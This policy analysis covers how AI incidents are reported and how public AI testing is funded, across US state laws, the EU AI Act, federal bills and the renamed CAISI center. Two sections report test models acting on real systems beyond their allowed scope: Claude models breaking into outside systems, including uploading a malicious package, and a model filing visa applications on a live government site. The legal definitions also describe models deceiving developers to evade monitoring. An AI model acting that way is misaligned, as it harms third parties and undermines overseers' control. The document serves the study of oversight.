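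The reports also described crowded airspace, poor communication with controllers and helicopters flying too high, which all matched the circumstances of the crash. But the FAA did not act in time on the data it had, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). In November 2026, the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* likewise concluded that the agency had not consistently used the information available to it. Even if an independent host keeps reports coming in, it cannot make the regulator respond to them.

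In the early 2000s, NASA also tried to measure rates by interviewing thousands of randomly chosen airline pilots about how often they had met particular problems in recent weeks and how much they had flown. Dividing the first answer by the second gives a rate that does not depend on who chooses to file a report. GAO judged the survey a successful proof of concept but found that NASA would have to fix weaknesses in the method before restarting it.

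In 2007 NASA refused to give the survey results to the Associated Press, saying they could damage public confidence in airlines. It released much of the data after an outcry in Congress. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and no legislature had told it to withhold the data, but it still had an interest in avoiding trouble with the industry.

### States, universities and a nonprofit

When the federal government stops collecting data, other institutions can take over some of the work. In 2017 California opened a gun violence research center at the University of California, Davis, in response to the CDC's long retreat from the subject. In 2018 the Pew Charitable Trusts noted that New Jersey was considering one too, and the state later opened a center at Rutgers University.

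California initially committed $5 million over five years. At $1 million a year, that was less than half of what the CDC had been spending before 1996. But the state had data that the CDC lacked. California requires dealers to report gun sales to its justice department, so researchers in the state can link records that federal law forbids ATF to combine. A Stanford University team used these records to follow 26 million adults and found in 2020 that men who owned handguns were about eight times as likely as other men to kill themselves with a gun. Gun owners later sued to stop the state from sharing their personal details with researchers. Their privacy concern was reasonable, but a state appeals court allowed the sharing in 2023.

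A state, unlike a university or charity, can compel reports within its borders. California's records contain little information about gun owners in Texas, and conclusions drawn from them may not hold there.

The Firearm Safety Among Children and Teens Consortium, based at the University of Michigan, connected researchers at a dozen universities and health systems and helped rebuild a field that had lost its people. Million and colleagues describe a successor network that requires its six projects to ask the same questions at two points in time, so that researchers can pool the answers. A Michigan archive preserves the data.

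The consortium could not force hospitals or police departments to hand over records. Researchers told Million and colleagues that they request files, sometimes thousands of pages long, from public agencies and pay for data stripped of detail. Many scale back or abandon their projects. The National Institutes of Health paid for the consortium and funds the newer projects, so the network depends on Congress for money. Several universities now have the expertise, which makes it harder to destroy, but one spending bill could still stop the collection of new data.

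The federal database of billion-dollar disasters moved to a nonprofit in 2025. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had estimated the cost of every American storm, flood, fire and drought that caused at least $1 billion in damage since 1980. In May 2025 it announced that it would stop updating the list, citing changing priorities, legal mandates and staffing. The executive branch made this decision without a rider from Congress. Adam Smith, the scientist who had led the work, joined the nonprofit Climate Central, which relaunched the database that October. Climate Central counted 14 such disasters in the first half of 2025, which caused about $101 billion in damage, more than half of it from the Los Angeles wildfires.

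The transfer worked because most of the raw figures came from outside NOAA, including from insurers, the federal flood insurance program and the Agriculture Department, and Smith already knew how to combine them. Climate Central cannot compel those sources to keep sharing their figures. The database also kept its old weaknesses. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had criticized NOAA for not disclosing enough of its data and methods, and a rising disaster count partly reflects more property in the path of storms.

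### AI incident collections

Several organizations outside any regulator now collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from news coverage. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020 and belongs to a small nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, which relies on grants, donations and volunteers. The database covers alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a link, usually to a news article. Editors check that the incident fits this definition, group articles about the same event and give the event a number.

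By the middle of 2025 the database had recorded more than 1,000 incidents. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, up 56 percent from the year before. Like a rise in reports to NASA, that increase is hard to interpret, because more people were using AI, more journalists were writing about it, and the editors may have found a different share of the stories. Aviation reports can at least be compared with the number of flights, but usually only the company that runs an AI system knows how often people use it and for what.

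The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, opened a monitor in 2023 that uses software to scan articles from a commercial news service. The software uses AI to pick out articles about harms from AI and groups them into events. It also tracks hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. The monitor counts hundreds of incidents in a typical month, more than the AI Incident Database's editors might accept in a year. The gap is mostly due to the difference in method, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. Software can cover far more news than volunteers can, but it may split one event into several or misread an article.

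Both collections miss incidents that journalists don't report. A chatbot that fakes a celebrity's endorsement will get coverage, while a hiring system that quietly rejects qualified applicants may not, because the applicants never learn why. News in English and from rich countries probably gets too much weight. The people who run the collections cannot demand a company's internal logs to find out what went wrong.

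But a single legislature would find it hard to shut them down. Member governments jointly fund the OECD, and anyone can download all of the AI Incident Database's records. If the database's donors stopped giving, those records would survive, but somebody would have to pay editors to find new incidents.

Companies know about failures that never reach the news, and some now share what they know with each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members fund the forum and decide what to share, and little of that information becomes public. A company may also hesitate to tell competitors about an embarrassing failure.

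MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, started a similar exchange in October 2024. Companies send it accounts of attacks on their AI systems, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing the accounts with other participants. The scheme covers security, so it would not normally capture a medical chatbot's bad advice. MITRE can offer anonymity, as NASA does, but it has no penalties to waive. Pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA could otherwise suspend them.

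MITRE's work also depends heavily on federal contracts. For more than two decades it has run the standard public list of software vulnerabilities with government money. In April 2025 it warned that the contract for the list would expire the next day, and the government extended it for 11 months. In May, the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database, which it had already been building under a European law. Security teams therefore have a second public source, which Congress does not fund.

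## Who receives AI incident reports, and how those channels could be cut

Volunteers, charities and industry groups learn only about AI failures that reach the news or that companies choose to share. A few laws now require companies to report. California's has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's and Illinois's start on January 1, 2027. The European Union (EU) has its own reporting rules, and the US road safety regulator collects crash reports on automated vehicles under a 2021 order.

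### Three states, one definition

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behavior), or steals or alters them, and this results in death or injury.
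- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
- The developer or user loses control of a model, and someone is injured or killed.
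- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Sending more information later is optional. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office has to review only those from developers.

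Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that its obligations were too vague. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law in almost the same words, but sets a shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining, or having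 good reason to believe, that it has occurred.

Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect in January, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definition and a 72-hour deadline. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, so one office cannot suppress a report unnoticed. In New York and Illinois, large developers can be fined up to $3 million for repeat violations.

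All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California officials can share reports with legislators and the governor, but may first redact what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The legislature's reason for secrecy is that releasing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is fair, since an account of how a model helped someone attack a power grid might help another attacker.

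Each state office must also write a yearly report with anonymous totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The laws require the offices to send these reports to the governor and legislators, but don't require them to publish the reports. So few companies train models this large that an anonymous summary may have to leave out nearly everything that would identify an incident. NASA can publish detailed accounts from pilots without identifying them because there are so many pilots.

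### Who pays the state offices

California's act provides no money for handling incident reports, so the Office of Emergency Services has to staff the work from its general budget. The act's plan for a public computing cluster takes effect only once the legislature funds it, but companies must report incidents even if no one has the budget to read the reports.

New York's office relies on assessments. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the department charges large developers shares of the full cost of administering the act, including overhead. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. In the funding provision, "assess" means to bill, though Government Technology's report that the new office "will assess large frontier developers" could be mistaken for a reference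 to safety evaluations.

The companies should be able to pay these bills easily. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would owe $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that has to pay.

Even with the assessments, legislators can still decide how much of the money the department may spend, because New York's constitution forbids payments from state funds without an appropriation. That makes the office more like the FDA than the consumer finance bureau. The law also sets no minimum budget, so a superintendent could shrink the office and lower the assessments, as happened at the Office of Financial Research.

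Illinois charges fees in a similar way, but its agency can add any deficit from earlier years to its estimate of the year's costs. If a surge of incidents costs more than expected, the agency can recover the difference from developers, provided it has the authority to spend the money in the first place.

### Europe's two channels

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and for the largest general-purpose models.

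In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems must report a "serious incident" to a national regulator. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but 10 for a death and 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure. Most high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. This in effect postpones the reports too.

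The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They cover models with "systemic risk," which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies that sign it also promise regular updates and a final report, which the American states leave optional. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that leaves the code is still bound by the act and its vaguer deadline.

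### Crash reports

In June 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, ordered makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The order applies if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was on within 30 seconds of the crash.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance merely because a vehicle needed towing. They must report minor crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly, and only if the crash causes more than $1,000 in property damage. The extra days matter little, since crash investigators rarely need to act within 24 hours. Dropping driver-assistance crashes that were reported only because of towing makes figures from before and after the change harder to compare.

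NHTSA publishes the individual crash reports, although companies can ask it to withhold some details, including the description of what happened. Outsiders can therefore count crashes by company, which they will not be able to do for incidents reported under the state AI laws. But NHTSA chose to publish the reports, and it issued the order under its general power to investigate defects. No statute requires the agency to collect these reports, so its administrator could withdraw the order without Congress's approval.

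| Law or order | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Duty to publish | Source of money | Shortest route to switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from records requests | Yearly totals to governor and legislators | State budget; none named in the act | Federal preemption |
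| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from records requests | Yearly totals to governor and legislators, from 2028 | Assessments on large developers | Federal preemption |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt from records requests | Yearly totals to governor and legislators, by 2029 | Fees on large developers | Federal preemption |
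| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | National regulators | Officials must protect confidential information | None for individual reports | National budgets | Another postponement by EU lawmakers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Officials must protect confidential information | None for individual reports | EU budget | An amending law; for the code's deadlines, a company's withdrawal |
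| US crash order | Crash with automation on | 5 days, or monthly for minor crashes | NHTSA | Companies can ask to withhold some details | None; NHTSA publishes by choice | Annual appropriation | The administrator withdraws the order |

One federal law could close all three state channels at once. A state legislature could cut off its own channel by leaving the office that receives the reports unstaffed, but the other two would continue.

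### The break-ins of summer 2026

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

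| Law | Would it have required a report? | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, if an incident had qualified |
| New York and Illinois | No, because neither law is in force yet; from 2027, probably not | State offices within 72 hours, if an incident qualified |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office within 5 days |
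| US crash order | No | Not applicable |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, if Congress enacts it | Probably | US secretary of commerce within 7 days |

California's definition does not fit this incident. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The definition's deception clause has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, which would not apply because these tests measured hacking. But the clause covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, whereas these models attacked other people's systems.

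The law would also have applied only if the models were above its computing threshold. Below that threshold, reporting in California is only "encouraged." A computing threshold is simple to check when training starts, but it can miss capable models trained more efficiently. The act requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, but they would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

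The developer also decides whether an incident qualifies. In this case, Anthropic itself found no concealment. The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a developer's logs, so a state official who doubted such a finding would need the attorney general to take up the matter.

Europe's code comes closer to requiring a report, because it lists cyberattacks and does not depend on a death. Anthropic, which signed the code, would still make the first judgment about whether a break-in was "serious". If it was, the five-day reporting deadline would run from when the company learned that its model was involved.

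A later disclosure fits the laws even less well. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic told the government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. No state law would have required a report, since nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. Yet regulators would want to hear about near misses like this one, where a model uses a real system after a practice one fails, before they lead to harm. This was the second time in one season that the most informative report came from a company with no clear duty to make it.

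### What Congress has proposed

The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) would create a federal reporting duty. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors it, and two California Democrats joined him in August 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, introduced on June 25.

PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, lists broader triggers than the states use. Developers would report attempts to evade oversight or deceive evaluators, theft of model weights, capabilities that enable cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and unprompted automation of AI research with serious security implications. They would have to report these within seven days, or sooner if the danger was imminent, even if no one had died, and send updates as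 they learned more. Fines could reach $2 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation.

The secretary of commerce could issue subpoenas and would have to warn congressional leaders of an imminent risk within 48 hours. The public would see none of the reports. Documents that a company wrote only to prepare a report could not be used against it in lawsuits or prosecutions, so its lawyers would have less reason to keep the report vague. This resembles the FAA's arrangement with pilots, except that the company could still be punished for the incident itself.

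The act's coverage depends on rules that do not exist yet. The secretary would have 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers, based on what the models can do. Using capabilities could avoid the problem with computing thresholds, but a secretary who disliked the law could make the criteria so strict that the act covered almost nobody.

Other bills would do less about incidents or address them as part of a larger package. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, would support only voluntary tracking of incidents and vulnerabilities. In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The FRONTIER Act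 grew out of the broader Great American AI Act.

By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills combined incident reporting with transparency rules and outside audits. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a federal duty to report AI model incidents. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

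The White House has moved faster, but on a weaker legal basis. After the visa disclosure, its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Companies that want government contracts, or approval for their next release, have good reason to cooperate. But the president can end a process like this as quickly as it began, and Congress did not require anyone to keep or publish the information collected.

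### Overriding the states

Members of Congress who want federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws have repeatedly turned to bills that are hard to vote down. In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into its budget reconciliation bill, alongside $500 million to modernize federal technology. To satisfy the Byrd rule's limits on such bills, Senate Republicans led by Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, so that a state could receive a share of $500 million in new funding only if it did not regulate AI.

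Some Republican governors opposed the proposed ban, and a last attempt to shorten it to five years failed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. California enacted SB 53 that September. If the House version had become law, the state probably could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

House Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to use the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, but the final version left the preemption measure out.

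President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some of their broadband money. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) attributes the order's especially large effect on California to the state having enacted more AI regulations than any other since 2016.

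An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can, and so can an agency that Congress has authorized to do so, but it is doubtful that a communications regulator has that authority over AI models. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal preemption move since that December, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat to withhold broadband money can still work without a court victory, because a state may drop a little-known AI law to keep funds that rural voters want.

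In January 2026, Representative Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, proposed a rider to protect state AI laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Limitation on preempting State law on artificial intelligence* (2026) would have barred using funds in one spending package to "preempt State law with respect to the regulation of artificial intelligence."

The package funds the White House and the FCC, so the rider could have stopped the FCC from adopting its standard. But the rider covered only money in "this Act", and a different bill funds the Justice and Commerce departments, so it would not have reached the lawsuits or the broadband grants. Officials could also have argued that studying a federal standard, or suing a state under an existing one, did not count as preempting a law. And no rider on agency spending could stop Congress from overriding state laws itself.

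The June 2026 House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further than the executive order could. It would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A three-year limit is much milder than a ten-year one, but it would still cover the period in which New York and Illinois are due to build their offices.

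### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument. A company trains a model in one state and sells it in all 50, so an incident seldom concerns only one state. If a model helps someone build a weapon, federal agencies hold the relevant intelligence and would lead the response. Sending the details to several state offices gives hackers and foreign spies more targets. A national system would also produce a single set of figures based on one definition, which researchers could compare over time.

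The burden of complying with many different laws is a weaker argument here than elsewhere in AI policy. The three states already share a definition, and a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026), so together they come close to a national standard. The burden would grow if other states wrote different definitions.

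The state laws also offer a way to have a single standard while the states keep their own copies of reports. Each lets a developer satisfy the state by following a federal reporting rule, if state officials find that rule at least roughly as strict as their own. New York still requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report when it goes to federal authorities, so the report would survive if either government lost its copy.

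California and Illinois do not require developers to send the state a copy of reports they file under an accepted federal substitute. California officials could therefore cut off the state's reports by accepting a substitute, without any federal preemption. The substitute can be a guidance document, which an agency can usually withdraw without the procedure needed to repeal a rule. If the agency withdrew it, the state office would have to revoke its approval and developers would again report to the state, but officials might take months to notice and act. Illinois is stricter, because the federal document must also require independent audits.

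### If the state duties fell first

Suppose Congress overrode the state laws in early 2027 and left the federal duty for a later bill. Several sources of information would remain, each with gaps:

- NHTSA would still receive crash reports, because its order is federal. They concern vehicles, not general-purpose models.
- The AI Office in Brussels would still receive reports about the largest models. American regulators and the public would have no right to see them.
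- Companies would still publish what they chose to, and could tell the White House task force. Those that stayed silent would face no penalty.
- Listed companies would still have to tell investors about events that matter to their finances. A near miss that cost a company nothing would rarely qualify.
- Journalists and the volunteer databases that rely on them would still record visible failures, but rarely those inside a company's own test environment, where the break-ins and visa filings began.

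California's and Illinois's acts also bar developers from punishing certain safety staff who report serious dangers to officials. An override broad enough to cover these acts could remove that protection, along with one of the few ways to learn about an incident that a company has decided not to report.

A promise of federal reporting would be slow to close the gap. Under H.R. 9477, developers would not know whether it covered them until the Commerce Department had written its rules, which could take 180 days or more. Stopgap funding could delay the start of that work. The Chemical Safety Board took 29 years to issue a reporting rule that Congress had clearly ordered it to write.

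Preemption could end state offices' duty to summarize the incident reports they already held, though it would not by itself destroy those reports. If an override ran from January 2027 to January 2030, New York and Illinois would each miss the date for their first yearly report, and California, which began collecting reports in 2026, might never have to release its first totals.

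## The weak legal and financial footing of public AI testing

Incident reports reach a regulator only after something has gone wrong. To find a dangerous ability earlier, a public body has to test AI models itself, which requires skilled staff, computing power, access to the models and a secure legal position. The US testing office has good staff and some access, but little money and no statute establishing it. In 2026 the administration replaced its director, renamed it and stopped it from publishing its assessments, all without a vote in Congress.

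The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on national security and foreign models. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence."

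An administration can set up an office inside an existing agency much faster than Congress can pass a law, but a later administration can remake the office just as fast. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* reports that the committee approved an earlier bill to establish an AI center by law, but Congress did not enact it. No law therefore requires the Commerce Department to keep its AI center open or to test any models. Companies submit their models voluntarily and can ignore the results.

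### "Up to" $10 million, and a loan

The center's money for fiscal 2026 comes from a sentence in the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending law. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the statement told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the center. Congress also told agencies to follow the statement and to seek the committees' approval before moving money between programs, so the instruction carries more weight than ordinary report language. But it set no minimum for the center, so NIST could have met the $55 million requirement with other AI projects and given the center almost nothing.

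The center received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). If its costs rose by 4 percent a year, as GAO's staff costs did, the third year's $10 million bought about 7.5 percent less than the first year's.

It also had a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to improve their computer systems. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger center, counts half of the loan in each year and so puts the fiscal 2026 budget at $15 million. But the loan had a narrower purpose, mainly to help federal agencies evaluate and adopt AI safely.

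For fiscal 2027 the president requested $27 million. This consists of an existing base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million, which would add 34 posts, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The same budget would cut NIST as a whole by 54 percent, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-time projects that members of Congress had requested, but NIST's quantum and biotechnology work would each lose about a third of their funding.

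Congress has not agreed on an amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft for the committee's own use on November 12. Meanwhile, the stopgap law funds the center at the previous year's rate. Unless some of the loan is left over, the center has about a third less to spend than a year ago.

| Source of the figure | Amount per year | Status |
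|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 instructions | Up to $10 million | In force, extended by the stopgap law |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | About $5 million | Covered fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Approved by a House committee; would still need an appropriation |
| Institute for Progress, limited center | $26 million | Estimate |
| President's fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | Awaiting Congress |
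| Institute for Progress, full center | $84 million | Estimate |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | Withdrawn in committee |

### What the assigned work would cost

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center much of the government's work on advanced AI. The Institute for Progress translated those tasks into staff, computing and contracts. It priced the four main groups of tasks as follows:

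- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government
- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to follow the field and run the tests
- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries

Managers, support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing raise the cost from $52 million to as much as $84 million. A $26 million version would run basic tests for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but would drop many secondary tasks.

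The estimate assumes that each staff position costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The think tank applied one rate to everybody, which it admits overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. It also consulted people at AI testing organizations, who are likely to favor a large program. The Action Plan recommends the work but doesn't legally require it, so a government could cut the cost by dropping tasks.

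Under NIST's own plan for the extra $16 million, most of the new technical staff would earn about $144,000 or $169,000, well below the $195,000 that the Institute for Progress assumed. Only about a third of the increase would go to salaries and benefits in the first year, partly because NIST expects the new posts to be vacant for a quarter of the year on average. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that recruiting testers is hard because they can earn much more in the private sector.

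The administration could have found some money itself. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress considers roughly 70 percent of it flexible. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, and other agencies could lend staff or pay the center for tests. Under the spending law's limits, a large transfer would probably have needed the appropriations committees' consent.

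### The events of 2026

In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, links his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

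The center also had little influence over the government's largest AI decision of the summer, when the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the models could do, and the center seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. But Transformer found that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

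In August, members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Fall resigned after a few months in the job. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, is now also acting director.

By early November the administration had asked officials at the renamed center to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement on condition of anonymity, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Because the arrangement is informal, there may be no written order for Congress or a court to examine.

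Apart from Fall's resignation, these were all executive branch actions. Congress had kept the center's budget flat and had not established it by statute, but it did not order the halt in publication. A rider with the same effect would normally have lapsed after a year, but the administration's halt has no expiry date.

### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would change

On June 18, 2026, Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would put the center into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish the center at NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The director would have to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, evaluate American and foreign systems, and help develop voluntary standards.

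A court could enforce the deadlines most easily. The center would also have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, and the secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages. A duty to "conduct evaluations" is much harder to enforce because it sets no number or schedule.

The director "may" release an assessment but would not have to, and could not release information that a company supplied unless the company agreed. The act would also bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. This is meant to make companies more willing to cooperate, much as the FAA's waiver encourages pilots to report. But it could leave officials unable to act on a dangerous finding if they learned of it through a company's cooperation. The act would give the center no power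 to make or enforce rules.

| 2026 | What happened | Who acted | Would the act have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Director removed after four days | White House | No; the act gives the director no fixed term |
| May | Company agreements removed from the website | Commerce Department | No; the act does not require their publication |
| June | Assessments no longer published | Administration | No; publication is optional |
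| After June | Successor resigned | The successor | No; the deadline covers only the first appointment |
| Autumn | Center renamed | Administration | Yes; the act sets the name |
| By November | Informal reporting to a White House office | Administration | Doubtful; the act places the center in NIST but lets the director advise White House bodies directly |

The act would still make the center much harder to abolish. It would also require the White House to include the director whenever it convenes agencies on AI policy, which might have given the center a larger part in the Mythos decision had it been in force. Transformer expects the added stability to help with recruitment. But the act would expire five years after it became law. If Congress passed it at the end of 2026, it would lapse three months into fiscal 2032, the last year for which it authorizes money.

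The act authorizes $20 million a year, and members of both parties wanted more. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, attributes the low figure to a House procedural rule that stops a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. Brian Babin, the chairman of the House Science Committee, supported a higher amount but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill."

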